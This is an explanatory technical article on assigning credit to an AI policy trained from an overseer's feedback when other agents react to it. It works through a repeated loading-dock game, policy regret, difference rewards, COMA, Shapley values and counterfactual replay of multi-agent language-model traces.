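# Training an AI policy on an overseer's feedback when other agents react to it

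## The overseer, the policy and the agents that react to it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring what it does, then making high-scoring behaviour more likely and low-scoring behaviour less likely. For many tasks nobody can write down a formula for the score, so people supply it by rating or comparing samples of behaviour. Developers of language models use this version, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, to make their models follow instructions.

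A policy is the rule, usually a trained model, that an AI system uses to choose its actions. The overseer is the person, model or procedure whose scores are used to train the policy. A correction is any signal from the overseer that makes some behaviour of the policy more or less likely. A co-player is another agent, human or artificial, whose actions affect the outcome the overseer uses to judge the policy.

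Standard training treats co-players as part of a fixed environment, which can fail when they react. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which crawlers gathering training data for language models competed for the same small code-hosting sites and accidentally knocked some of them offline. Adaptive agents are agents that change their behaviour in response to what others do, either within an interaction or by learning between interactions. When co-players are adaptive, an overseer judging whether an action was good has to consider what they would have done if the policy had acted differently.

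### From a score to a changed policy

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) divides the feedback loop into steps. The policy acts while a person watches. The person reacts with a rating, a comparison or a spoken remark. A translation step turns that reaction into a number attached to a target, the stretch of behaviour being judged. A second model, called the reward model, learns from these numbers to estimate how good a piece of behaviour is. The training procedure then adjusts the policy to earn more reward from that model. The target can be short or long. In the paper's example of a household robot, a person might score the placing of one object or the cleaning of a whole room.

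The final adjustment often uses a policy gradient. For each action the policy took, the procedure estimates an advantage: how much better things went than they usually go from that situation. It then changes the model's parameters according to

change in parameters ∝ advantage of aₜ × ∇ log π(aₜ | sₜ),

where π is the policy, sₜ the situation at step t and aₜ the action taken there. The second factor is the direction in parameter space that makes aₜ more probable, so a positive advantage raises the action's probability and a negative one lowers it. To estimate the advantage for language models, Piche and colleagues play the same game several times from the same random seed and subtract from each run's return (its summed scores, with later ones discounted) the average return of the other runs. The update contains no term for why a return was high. If a co-player's generosity produced it, the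 policy's actions get the credit all the same.

Overseers can give feedback on outcomes or on actions. Outcome feedback scores what happened after the policy acted. Action feedback scores the action itself and what the overseer expects from it, before the outcome is seen or without regard to it. Comparing whole stretches of behaviour is closer to outcome feedback, and Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021) note in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* that this makes it less demanding for the trainer. Pressing "good" or "bad" while the agent works is closer to action feedback, but the press is ambiguous. Some algorithms treat it as an instant rating of the current decision, while others, such as TAMER, treat it as a forecast of how things will go after this decision if the agent then behaves as the trainer would like. In one test with synthetic feedback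 that Zhang and colleagues describe, whether the algorithms converged depended critically on whether the feedback matched the interpretation built into them.

Forecasting an action's effects requires predicting how the co-players will react. An overseer who rates an action lower because it will annoy a co-player has already guessed at that reaction, so feedback on actions still depends on predicting reactions, but the overseer makes the prediction.

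### The loading dock

In each round, every agent i chooses an action aᵢ and receives a score rᵢ(a₁, …, aₙ), which depends on everyone's actions. Agent i's expected total score over a whole run is Jᵢ(π₁, …, πₙ), where πᵢ is agent i's policy. Agent 1's overseer can change only π₁, but judges it by a total that depends on all n policies.

Take two delivery companies whose dispatch agents, A and B, share a loading dock. In each round each agent either keeps to its own slot or takes the other's. The scores are completed deliveries, A's first:

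| | B keeps | B takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A takes** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's overseer sees only A's deliveries. The agents face a prisoner's dilemma, the standard model of a conflict between individual and joint interest. If they meet once, the only equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither gains by switching alone) is for both to take. Repeated play also allows cooperative equilibria, but *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) describes them as notoriously hard to reach when each agent simply maximises its own reward.

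Suppose B keeps with probability q whatever A does. Taking then earns A an average of 4q + 1(1 − q) = 3q + 1 deliveries in a round, and keeping earns 3q. Taking earns one more delivery for every value of q, so an overseer who scores each round only by that round's outcome will always push A towards taking.

Now suppose B reacts to A with a policy known as tit-for-tat, keeping in the first round and then copying A's previous move. If A keeps for ten rounds, it earns 3 each time. If A takes for ten rounds, it earns 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, because B takes too from the second round on.

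| A's total over ten rounds | A always keeps | A always takes |
|---|---|---|
| B always keeps | 30 | 40 |
| B copies A's last move | 30 | 13 |

The right correction therefore depends on how B reacts. Suppose the group comparison described above is applied to these totals, with four runs in which A happens to take throughout one and keep throughout the other three. Against the B that always keeps, the taking run has an advantage of 40 − 30 = +10, so training makes taking more likely. Against the copying B, the taking run has an advantage of 13 − 30 = −17, so training makes taking less likely.

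How much behaviour the overseer scores at once also matters. Suppose A takes in round one against the copying B and keeps from then on. A earns 4, then 0 as B copies the take, then 3 in each of the last eight rounds: 28 in all, two fewer than if it had kept throughout. Scored round by round, the take in round one looks like A's best move and the keep in round two looks like its worst, although the take caused both results. A score for the whole run puts the cost where it belongs. (It also teaches a trick. Keeping for nine rounds and taking in the tenth earns 31, since B has no round left in which to respond. Theorists usually avoid this by letting the game continue indefinitely.)

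The overseer could instead add a judgement of the action. *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?* (2026) builds on such a reward for a language model playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma against a tit-for-tat opponent. The reward is the game payoff plus 0.5 times a moral judgement of the action. In the dock, taking is worth one extra delivery in any given round, so at that weight the judgement would have to rate taking more than two points below keeping to reverse the round-by-round preference for taking. The reversal would hold whatever B's policy was. The ten-round totals also favour keeping if B copies A, but if B always keeps, A's company gets ten fewer deliveries a run under this correction.

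### What the overseer holds fixed

To judge what A contributed, an overseer compares what happened with what would have happened if A had acted differently. The overseer has to decide what to hold fixed in this comparison, which can be B's actions, B's policy, or only B's learning rule.

Holding B's actions fixed means replaying the record with only A's moves changed. Suppose A kept for ten rounds against the copying B and earned 30. B's recorded moves are ten keeps, against which ten takes would have earned 40, so by this comparison A was wrong to keep. Now suppose A took for ten rounds and earned 13. B's recorded moves are one keep and nine takes, against which ten keeps would have earned 3, so by this comparison A was right to take. Ten takes earn 10 more than ten keeps against any other record of B's moves too.

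Researchers in online learning, which studies agents that must choose repeatedly without knowing what comes next, long used this comparison under the name regret. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) objected to it in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. Let X₁, X₂, … be the learner's moves, y₁, y₂, … the alternative moves, and fₜ the loss function in round t. Standard regret compares the learner's actual loss with fₜ(X₁, …, Xₜ₋₁, yₜ), in which the other side still reacts to earlier moves that the learner would not have made under the alternative. They replaced this with fₜ(y₁, …, yₜ), in which the other side reacts to the alternative moves, and called the resulting measure policy regret.

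Policy regret holds B's policy fixed and lets B respond within the run. In the dock example, the comparison becomes 30 against 13 in favour of keeping. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) finds the same reversal in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the paper's payoffs, two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, while two players who minimise standard regret end up defecting against each other and earn 0.2. Tit-for-tat still does badly by the standard measure, because its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, but it does well by the paper's own measure, which lets all players respond to the history of play.

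The two comparisons do not always conflict. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, construct an opponent against which every sequence of play that does well on one measure must do badly on the other. They also prove that the conflict disappears when both players are self-interested and use stable learning algorithms, meaning that the other player's last few moves barely change what the algorithm does next. This is somewhat reassuring for an overseer whose co-players learn slowly. Liu and colleagues reply that an assumption of this kind rules out much of the adaptability at issue. For example, it rules out the copying B, whose behaviour depends only on A's last move.

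Trial and error can show the overseer how B responds only if B's memory is short. Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learning algorithm can guarantee low policy regret against every adaptive opponent, because an opponent may base all its later moves on the learner's first one. If A takes in round one and B responds by taking in every later round, A cannot discover later in that run what keeping would have brought. For a B that reacts only to the last few moves, Arora, Dekel and Tewari have the learner repeat one action for a block longer than B's memory and score the block by its average. Against the copying B, in blocks of ten rounds, keeping averages at least 2.7 and taking at most 1.3, whatever A did in the block before. Even a method that ignores B's reactions would favour keeping if it compared these averages.

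B's policy may also change, because B's company trains its agent too, perhaps on the same runs in which A took its slot. An overseer who allows for this holds fixed only B's learning rule, which is how B's experience turns into a new policy. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) models this rule as a fixed map from the last m policies of the learner (here A) to the next policy of the opponent (B). The benchmark is then the best policy A could have kept throughout, scored against the version of B that policy would have produced.

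Suppose B starts out always keeping, and after each ten-round run its company switches it to whichever of always keeping and always taking would have earned B more against A's policy. A plays one policy for five runs:

| A's total over five runs | B always keeps | B learns after each run |
|---|---|---|
| A always keeps | 150 | 30 |
| A always takes | 200 | 80 |
| A copies B's last move | 150 | 150 |

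An overseer who treats B's policy as fixed will train A to take. Once B learns, taking earns A 40 in the first run and 10 in each later run. Always keeping earns A even less, because B learns to take from an agent that never retaliates. Copying B earns A the most, because B then profits most by keeping.

Experiments with trained agents support this from B's side. In *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning* (2017), a selfish learner learned to exploit a partner that always cooperated, but learned to cooperate with one that reciprocated, which left both better off. Piche and colleagues found a similar contrast with language models in a game where players exchange messages and split coins. A model learning from its own payoffs learned to exploit a frozen GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that they ran at low reasoning effort. Against a frozen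 agent that they had trained to reciprocate, the same method converged to cooperation. Both experiments used two players, so they are weak evidence about a dock with twenty companies, where it may be unclear whom to answer. Acting to influence what another agent learns is called opponent shaping, and it can help or harm that agent.

Work on causality has separately arrived at a similar division. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) considers a worker who decides whether to go to university and a hiring system that decides whether to offer a job. Suppose an intervention forces the worker to go to university. If it happens after the hiring system has settled its rule, the system can respond to the degree only as that rule dictates, which corresponds to holding B's policy fixed. If the intervention is announced beforehand, the system can choose a new rule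 in response. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge, 2024) also treats this timing as decisive, because it determines whether an agent can adapt its policy.

The announced version is close to holding only B's learning rule fixed, except that these agents choose rationally and immediately, while a trained agent adjusts step by step. It can also have several answers. Even before anyone intervenes, the worker in the example can expect a payoff of 5, 4 or 3.5, depending on which equilibrium the two sides have reached. An overseer who asks what A contributed, given that B would have chosen again, may therefore get only a range of values.

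The overseer also needs to know more for each successive choice. A log of the run is enough to hold B's actions fixed. Holding B's policy fixed requires a good model of B or the chance to run A against B again. Holding only the learning rule fixed requires knowing how another company trains its agent, which A's overseer rarely will.

### Where the feedback goes wrong

This arrangement leads to four failures. Wrong credit occurs when the scoring method penalizes A for what B did, as when A earns 0 for keeping because B took the slot. Wrong attribution occurs when the overseer misjudges who caused an outcome, such as by blaming A's scheduling for a delay that began with B. Feedback becomes stale when B changes after the overseer has given it, so that A continues to take because taking once earned 4, long after B has begun to take in response. The overseer rewards exploitation when A's score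 rises at B's expense. If B always keeps, A gains ten extra deliveries by taking for ten rounds while B loses thirty, but the score that trains A includes only A's gain.

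## Measuring one agent's contribution to a shared outcome

In the loading dock, each overseer could count its own company's deliveries, but agents that work as a team often produce a single result, such as a finished job or a won game. The simplest way to train them is to give every agent the same score for that result, which makes it hard to avoid giving some agents more or less credit than they earned.

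### One score for the whole team

When agents A and B share a score, training on it reinforces A's idling if B finishes the job and discourages A's good work if B spoils it. A judge who looks only at the joint result has similar trouble. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to rank pairs of situations for training, and argues that when one agent's action helps and another's hurts, the effects cancel and the model has no clear basis for ranking.

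These errors average out over enough runs, because runs in which A works will score higher on average if A's work helps. But larger teams require more runs. Suppose each agent flips a fair coin to decide whether to work or idle, and the team's score is the number of agents that worked. A's work always adds 1 to the score. The rest of the score has a variance of 0.25 with one teammate and 24.75 with 99, so an overseer who compares A's working runs with its idle runs needs 99 times as many runs in the larger team to estimate A's contribution equally precisely.

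The same thing happens to the policy gradient. Yang and Liu (2026), in *Descent-Guided Policy Gradient for Scalable Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, give an approximate formula for a team of N agents:

variance of agent i's gradient estimate ≈ σ²(own exploration) + (N − 1) × σ²(others' exploration).

*Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Kuba, Wen and colleagues, 2021) compares a learner scored on everyone's joint action with one that already knows the average value of each of its own actions. It proves that the first learner's gradient estimate has at most (n − 1)(εB)²/(1 − γ²) more variance. Here n is the number of agents, ε is the most that one agent's action can differ in value from that agent's average, B is the largest possible size of ∇ log π, and γ is the discount on later scores. Because this is an upper limit, the noise can grow in proportion to the size of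 the team but need not.

Variance is also an incomplete measure of the difficulty. In a toy problem in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2017), the chance that a gradient step points in the right direction falls exponentially as the number of agents grows, even though the variance of the gradient also falls. With many agents, the score is almost always zero, so it varies little and provides little information for training.

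An overseer could avoid the noise by scoring each agent on its own results, but what is good for one agent may be bad for the team. Wolpert and Tumer (2011), in *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox*, give an example in which six travellers split evenly between two roads, at a cost of 83 each. After a new link joins the two roads, each traveller picks the route with the lowest cost for itself, and they settle at 92 each. Under the example's cost formulas, if one traveller left the new link for an old route, its own cost would rise from 92 to 93, but the total for all six would fall from 552 to 524. An overseer who scores that traveller on its own cost will therefore train it to stay on the link.

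### Difference rewards

A difference reward starts from the team's score and subtracts the score the team would have had with a default action in place of A's:

D_A = G(a_A, a_others) − G(c_A, a_others),

where G is the team's score, a_A is what A did, a_others is what everyone else did and c_A is the default. To compute it, the overseer records everyone's actions, swaps A's for the default, scores the altered record and takes the difference.

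In the road example, let the default be staying at home. The total cost for the other five travellers would then be 399. A traveller on the new link adds 552 − 399 = 153 to the total cost, and on an old route it would add 524 − 399 = 125. Training the traveller to minimise this added cost moves it off the link, which is the right result for the group. Subtracting the cost that the other five would have incurred anyway also removes much of the noise.

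A's action appears only in the first term, so any change of action that raises D_A raises G by the same amount. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls a score "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the score rises. The team's score is also factored when every agent receives it, but Tumer and Wolpert point out in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* that everyone else's effect on that score dilutes each agent's own.

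The overseer needs the scoring function as well as the record. If a complicated process produces the score, the overseer needs a simulator and must simulate one additional outcome per agent. Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, add that in many applications the default is hard to choose.

The default action stands in for what A did. It could be doing nothing, a routine action, or an average over what A usually does. Suppose B has done its part, and the team scores 10 if A works carefully, 6 if A works sloppily and 0 if A idles. If A works carefully half the time and sloppily the other half, the team's average score is 8.

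| A's action | Team's score | Credit against idling | Credit against sloppy work | Credit against A's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 10 | 10 | 4 | 2 |
| Sloppy work | 6 | 6 | 0 | −2 |
| Idling | 0 | 0 | −6 | −8 |

The actions rank in the same order, with the same gaps between them, in every column, so A should eventually learn the same behaviour from each. But the columns give different measures of A's contribution, and they differ even on whether sloppy work helped.

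The default also affects how quickly agents learn, because some defaults remove more of the noise that other agents add. Tumer and Wolpert tested this on teams of 100 to 1,000 agents. Each agent decided whether to include one faulty measuring device in a set, and the team's goal was to make the set's errors cancel out. In teams of 100, agents that learned from the team's score struggled, and agents whose credit compared their action with an average action did best. As the teams grew, only the agents compared with an average action made good use of the larger choice of devices. Agents with a fixed default improved with team size about as fast as random selection did.

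### COMA's counterfactual baseline

Foerster and colleagues wanted difference rewards without a simulator or a hand-picked default. Their method, counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients or COMA, computes A's advantage as

advantage of a_A = Q(s, a_A, a_others) − Σ π_A(a′ | h_A) × Q(s, a′, a_others),

where the sum runs over every action a′ open to A. Q is the expected total score from situation s onwards if the agents take the listed actions now and follow their current policies afterwards, and h_A is what A has seen and done so far. The subtracted sum is A's average score given what the others are doing at that moment, weighted by how often A's own policy would choose each action.

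A neural network called a critic estimates Q. The overseer runs the team, records the situation and everyone's actions, and trains the critic to predict the scores that followed. For each moment in a run, the critic takes in the other agents' actions and outputs a value for each action A could have taken, so one pass produces every value the formula needs. The advantage replaces the raw score in the policy gradient. Subtracting the average does not change the expected gradient, because the average does not depend on which action A took. COMA needs many runs with everyone's actions recorded, but only during training.

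Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on small battles in the video game StarCraft, where a separate policy controls each unit and all units share one score. They compared it with independent learners and with a version that used the same kind of critic but subtracted the ordinary average over all agents' actions.

| Battles won (%) | 3 marines | 5 marines | 5 wraiths | 2 dragoons and 3 zealots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
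| Better of two independent learners | 56 | 63 | 57 | 27 |
| Joint critic, ordinary average | 83 | 71 | 76 | 39 |
| COMA | 87 | 81 | 82 | 47 |

On three of the four maps, most of the improvement over independent learning came with the joint critic. The counterfactual average added between 4 and 10 points. The difference favours COMA on every map, but the 95% intervals for the counterfactual and ordinary averages overlap on all maps except the wraith map. The enemy units followed the game's hand-written rules and did not learn, so the experiment does not test credit assignment among opponents that adapt.

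Kuba and colleagues show that COMA's baseline removes the factor n − 1 from their upper bound on the extra variance. The remaining variance comes from the agent's own exploration and can be large. In their example, an agent has three actions worth 2, 1 and 100, and chooses them with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. Subtracting the average value, 11.7, gives the most common action −9.7 and the best action +88.3. The variance of the gradient estimate is then 1,015, and a baseline that gives the rare actions more weight reduces it to 673.

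Yang and Liu, however, say that noise grows with the size of the team under both COMA and difference rewards. Both positions may be right, because Kuba and colleagues assume a critic that gives exact values, while a real critic must learn them from the noisy shared scores. Yang and Liu supplement the shared score with an engineering model of a well-run system, such as one with evenly loaded servers, and credit each agent for moving the system towards that state. Their agents converged within 10 episodes on average in teams of up to 1,500. The method requires a model of what the system should look like, and an overseer will seldom have one when its policy meets other companies' agents.

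### The Shapley value

Suppose a finished job is worth 10, either A or B can finish it alone, and both work on it. Without A the team would still have scored 10, so A's difference reward is 10 − 10 = 0. B's is also 0, so neither agent gets credit for the finished job. Now suppose the job needs both of them. Without A the team would have scored 0, so A's difference reward is 10 − 0 = 10. B's is also 10, so the agents get a total of 20 points of credit for a job worth 10.

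The Shapley value, from the theory of cooperative games, always shares out exactly what the group achieved. Let v(S) be the score that a group S would reach without the other agents. Add the agents to an empty group one at a time, note how much the score rises when A joins, and average this rise over every possible order of joining. For n agents,

φ_A = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with A) − v(S) ],

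where the sum runs over all groups S that leave A out, and |S| is the number of agents in S. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of S come before A. The values of all the agents add up to v(everyone) − v(nobody), a property known as efficiency.

A adds an average of 5 whether either agent can finish the job alone or the job needs both. In the first case, A adds 10 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. In the second case, these amounts are swapped.

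| Credit to A and B | Either can finish | The job needs both |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward | 0 and 0 | 10 and 10 |
| Shapley value | 5 and 5 | 5 and 5 |

In related work on policy gradients, Kuba and colleagues prove that if the agents' actions are fixed one at a time, in any order, the successive gains in expected score add up to the advantage of the joint action. A's share of that advantage depends on its place in the order. The Shapley value removes this dependence by averaging A's share over all possible orders.

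An even split is useful for dividing a payment, but it can train agents to do the wrong thing. Suppose either of two agents, A and B, can finish a job worth 10 to the team, and each agent that works reduces the team's reward by 3. The team gets 7 if one agent works and 4 if both do. When both work, A's difference reward is 4 − 7 = −3, which discourages the duplicated effort. A's Shapley value is the average of 7 and −3, or 2. Since A would get 0 for idling, an overseer who trains on Shapley values will keep A working even though the team would do better if A stopped. Difference rewards are risky too, because B also receives −3, and if both agents respond by stopping at once, nobody does the job.

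The Shapley value also requires far more data because it needs a score for every possible group of agents, which means 4 groups for two agents and 1,048,576 for twenty. An overseer can estimate it from a sample of the orders in which agents join, but most of the groups will never have worked alone, so the overseer still has to decide what default to assume for the missing agents and how the remaining agents would behave without them.

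### When the other agent would have adapted

Suppose A and B finish a job together and score 10. If the overseer removes A's work from the record and leaves B's actions as they were, the job fails and the score is 0, so A's contribution is 10. But if B was monitoring progress and would have covered for A's missing part well enough to score 8, A's contribution after accounting for B's reaction is 10 − 8 = 2.

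Both figures are correct. The overseer gets 10 by holding B's actions fixed and 2 by holding B's policy fixed. If B's company would have trained B to work without A, B might have learned to reach 10 alone. In that case, A's contribution would be 0 with only B's learning rule held fixed.

| Method | What it holds fixed about B | A's credit for working |
|---|---|---|
| Difference reward computed from the record | B's actions | 10 |
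| COMA | B's action at that moment, then B's current policy | 2 more than for idling, if B can respond later |
| Shapley value | Whatever the overseer assumes when scoring B alone | 5 if B's actions stay fixed, 1 if B responds |

(The Shapley figures assume that A alone would score 0. If B responds, A adds 0 by joining first and 2 by joining second.)

COMA gives 2 because its critic predicts the whole remaining score under everyone's current policies, which includes B covering for A at later steps. If B has to act at the same time as A and gets no later chance to cover, the gap between A working and idling is 10 again. The critic also needs enough examples of A idling to predict how B responds. If B's company retrains B, the critic's values are out of date because they are based on B's old policy.

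Holding B's actions fixed can also break the guarantee that a higher difference reward means a higher team score. Suppose the team scores 7 if A works and 8 if A idles and B covers, so A should idle. The difference reward is calculated from the record of each run, with idling as the default action. In the run where A worked, B did not cover, so replacing A's work with idling while keeping B's actions the same gives a score of 0, and A's credit is 7 − 0 = 7. In the run where A idled, A had already taken the default action, so its credit is 8 − 8 = 0. Training on these credits makes A work, and the team scores 1 less each time than if A had idled. The guarantee assumes that A's action doesn't affect the subtracted term, but here it does, because B's recorded actions are a response to what A did.

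Wolpert and Tumer deal with this by resetting A's action and everything it affects, including B's responses. In the example, this subtracts 0 from both runs, leaving credits of 7 and 8, which are in the right order. They prove that such a score is factored however the agents react. This makes it a sound training signal, but because the altered record may be one that could never have occurred, the score doesn't estimate what would have happened without A.

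In practice, somebody has to list what A's action affects. When Wolpert and Tumer applied the method to routers in a data network, they left out effects that pass through other routers' observations of the traffic or through their learning. They describe their list as "clearly rather poor", but networks whose routers chose the shortest path still had costs up to 32% higher than networks using their method. Rough credit may be good enough when one designer sets every agent's goals, but this result is a weaker precedent for A and B, whose overseers want different things.

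Lin and colleagues have a language-model judge evaluate whether an agent's action helps the team, assuming that its teammate will take the best action for the team. This is meant to prevent deadlocks, in which each agent keeps adjusting to the other's last move, and to stop agents from learning to compensate for a lazy partner. The assumption suits a team whose members are all learning the same task. But an outside agent with its own interests may never behave as assumed, and A would then get credit for actions that work only with an ideal partner.

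### Credit within one observed run

COMA credits A with an action's average value. An overseer reviewing a particular run may instead want to know what would have happened in that run if one action had been different and luck had been the same. To estimate this, the overseer uses the record as evidence about the chance events, then holds those events fixed while changing the action.

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) uses the Shapley value to divide credit among agents. It changes one agent's action in an observed run and measures how much of the effect came through each agent's later behaviour. It does this by letting some agents respond to the change while holding the others to the actions they actually took. The method is well suited to a case like the one above, where B's response accounts for the whole difference between a contribution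 of 10 and one of 2.

*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) also conditions on the observed run, but its players are the successive actions of a single agent, so it divides credit among the steps of the run and gives no separate share to a co-player. The method replaces the actions at a chosen set of steps with actions from a baseline policy, which serves as the default. It then works forward through the run, reusing the recorded outcome while the situation and action match the record and drawing a new one where they differ. The observed score minus the new score is the joint contribution of the replaced actions, and the Shapley formula divides it among the steps. If A's overseer used this method, B would be part of the environment and would respond according to its current policy, which the method would hold fixed.

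Li and colleagues tested whether their method separates skill from luck. In a 100-step task, the agent's first action leads either to a branch where its last action decides the reward or to one where a coin toss does. Their method gives the last action no credit on the coin-toss branch. When the coin toss was the only source of noise in the rewards, several older methods learned the task as well or better. With more noise added, theirs beat all the others, because the same noise appears in both the real and the altered run and cancels out. In a second task, which required an unbroken chain of correct actions, it was the only method that worked on chains much longer than ten steps. It also used 16 additional simulated runs for every real one, and did not outperform the other methods once those runs were counted.

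The choice of default also affects how credit is divided among an agent's steps. In a small grid world, an agent collects a key, unlocks a door and walks to a goal in 13 steps. If the default is random behaviour, credit is spread almost evenly over the steps, because each one has to be right. If the default is a policy that walks towards the goal but ignores walls, the steps after the door get almost no credit. The credit goes to picking up the key, opening the door and the moves in the first room that the default policy would have got wrong.

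## Replaying a run to value one agent's message

To find out what a warehouse robot's left turn was worth, an overseer would have to put every robot, box and person back where they were and try a right turn instead. This is rarely possible, so COMA trains a critic to predict the result. Prediction can be unnecessary for teams of language-model agents, because they often affect one another only through text. The trace of a run is the recorded sequence of its messages, tool calls and decisions. If the trace contains everything that later agents read, the overseer can replace any message and rerun the team from that point.

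*The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method called C3, short for credit assignment by counterfactual continuation. Researchers had already valued the steps of a single language model by rerunning it from the middle of its answer, and MALT, a 2024 method for teams, labelled each agent's outputs according to how sampled continuations turned out. In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces*, Zhang (2026) collected 84 works on or around the training of such teams up to May 2026, and classed only C3 as explicitly estimating a single message's worth by comparing it with alternatives.

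### What the trace has to contain

In the smallest team that Chen and colleagues study, a Reasoner writes a plan for a mathematics problem. An Actor then reads the problem and the plan and writes a solution, which a program marks as right or wrong. A fixed template combines the problem and the plan into the Actor's prompt, so the overseer can substitute a different plan and run the Actor to sample what the team would have done with it.

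For larger teams, Chen and colleagues state the condition in terms of probabilities. If the overseer resets the team to the trace as it stood before a message and inserts an alternative, everything that follows must have the same probabilities as if the overseer had reset the team's complete state. When this holds, the trace can be treated as the complete state.

A system meets the condition if its trace includes every tool result, every memory and every decision about who acts next. A random component, such as a search tool whose results vary, can run again as long as its new result comes from the distribution it would have had at that point. This adds noise but no bias. If anything else affects what follows, the guarantee fails. Chen and colleagues advise assuming that it fails for any system unless hidden influences have been ruled out.

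### How C3 scores a message

The overseer freezes the team's current policies, runs the team on a problem and keeps the trace. At a chosen message, the agent whose turn it is writes n alternatives from the same context. The overseer inserts each alternative in turn and lets the later agents finish the run c times. If Q̂ⱼ is the average final score of the runs that continue from alternative j, then

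credit of alternative j = Q̂ⱼ − average of Q̂ over the other n − 1 alternatives.

Suppose the Reasoner writes four plans and the Actor attempts the problem four times with each:

| | Correct solutions | Average score | Average of the other three | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0.33 | +0.67 |
| Plan 2 | 3 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 | +0.33 |
| Plan 3 | 1 of 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.33 |
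| Plan 4 | 0 of 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | −0.67 |

The policy gradient uses these credits as advantages. They are unbiased because the same policy wrote all four plans, so the other three are worth, on average, what the Reasoner's plans are usually worth on this problem. Each plan is compared only with the other three, so a good plan doesn't raise the standard it is measured against.

C3 holds fixed both everything before the message and the policies of the agents that act after it. Those agents' actions can still change, because their reactions are part of the message's value. COMA's critic is meant to predict this value.

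### How much noise remains

The score of plan 1 varies between continuations because the Actor does not always write the same solution. Let s² be the variance of the final score across continuations of one message. The average of c continuations then has variance s²/c, and the average of the other n − 1 alternatives has variance s²/((n − 1)c). The two add up. If B = nc is the number of runs the overseer spends on this message,

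variance of the credit = s²n² / (B(n − 1)).

Four alternatives with four continuations each take 16 runs and give the credit a variance of s²/3. If a message leads to a correct answer half the time, s² is 0.25 and the credit has a standard deviation of about 0.29, so the gap between plans 2 and 3 in the table could easily be due to chance. For a given B, the variance is smallest at n = 2, but two alternatives allow only one comparison.

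The formula has no term for the number of agents, and the noise that Chen and colleagues measured in six teams was between 0.90 and 1.07 times the predicted amount. Larger teams are still harder to train this way. The researchers ranked the alternatives for each team's first message twice, using half of the continuations each time, and compared the two rankings by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

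| Team | Correlation between the two rankings | Variance of the alternatives' true values | Noise variance of a four-run average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agents | 0.64 | 0.077 | 0.023 |
| 3 agents | 0.16 | 0.014 | 0.038 |
| 5 agents | 0.15 | 0.011 | 0.041 |
| 10 agents | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.049 |

The noise roughly doubles from two agents to ten, because more happens after the first message and s² grows. The true values change more, becoming almost equal, because the first agent in the team of ten only restates the problem and the nine others can make up for a poor restatement. At these values, an overseer would need about 65 continuations of each alternative to make the noise as small as the differences between the true values. Nearly equal values may be correct for a message that hardly matters, but replay takes many runs to establish that.

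### Tests against a critic and in training

Because C3 can run the alternatives, Chen and colleagues could check how well a critic predicts their outcomes. They took 500 first messages from the two-agent team, with four alternatives for each message and four continuations of each alternative, and trained a critic on 400 of the messages. For the other 100, they ran 16 fresh continuations of each alternative to get a reference ranking. C3's ranking from four continuations had a correlation of 0.69 with the reference, and the critic's had 0.29. A ranking from a second set of 16 continuations had a correlation of 0.73, so C3 did almost as well with four continuations as it would have with 16. Training the critic on four times as much data did not bring its correlation close to C3's.

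The critic was a small model that scored the held-out messages without any new runs, while C3 used 16 runs for each set of four. This critic was a poor substitute for replay on the team where replay works best, though a larger critic might do better.

Chen and colleagues compared training with C3 to training with two standard methods. MAPPO trains a central critic to predict how well the team will do from each point, and uses the predictions to calculate each message's advantage. MAGRPO runs the team several times on the same problem, compares each run's score with the group's average, and gives every message in a run the same credit. Each method got eight finished runs per problem, which C3 used for two plans with four solutions each. All three started from Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and one of the tests was MATH500, a set of mathematics problems. Both training and testing limited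 the length of each message in tokens (words or parts of words).

| Correct on MATH500 (%) | 512-token limit | 2,048-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 88.5 |
| MAPPO | 69.3 | 88.9 |
| MAGRPO | 74.5 | 89.0, then 1.9 after training broke down |
| C3 | 82.8 | 89.5 |

Under the shorter limit, C3 beat MAGRPO by 8.28 points over five training runs, with a 95% interval from 7.48 to 9.08. On the three other mathematics tests, the differences were too small to distinguish from chance. The untrained model scored 88.5 under the longer limit, higher than any trained model scored under the shorter one, so much of C3's lead probably came from teaching the agents to finish within 512 tokens. Under the longer limit, C3 led MAPPO by 0.6 points, with one trained model per method.

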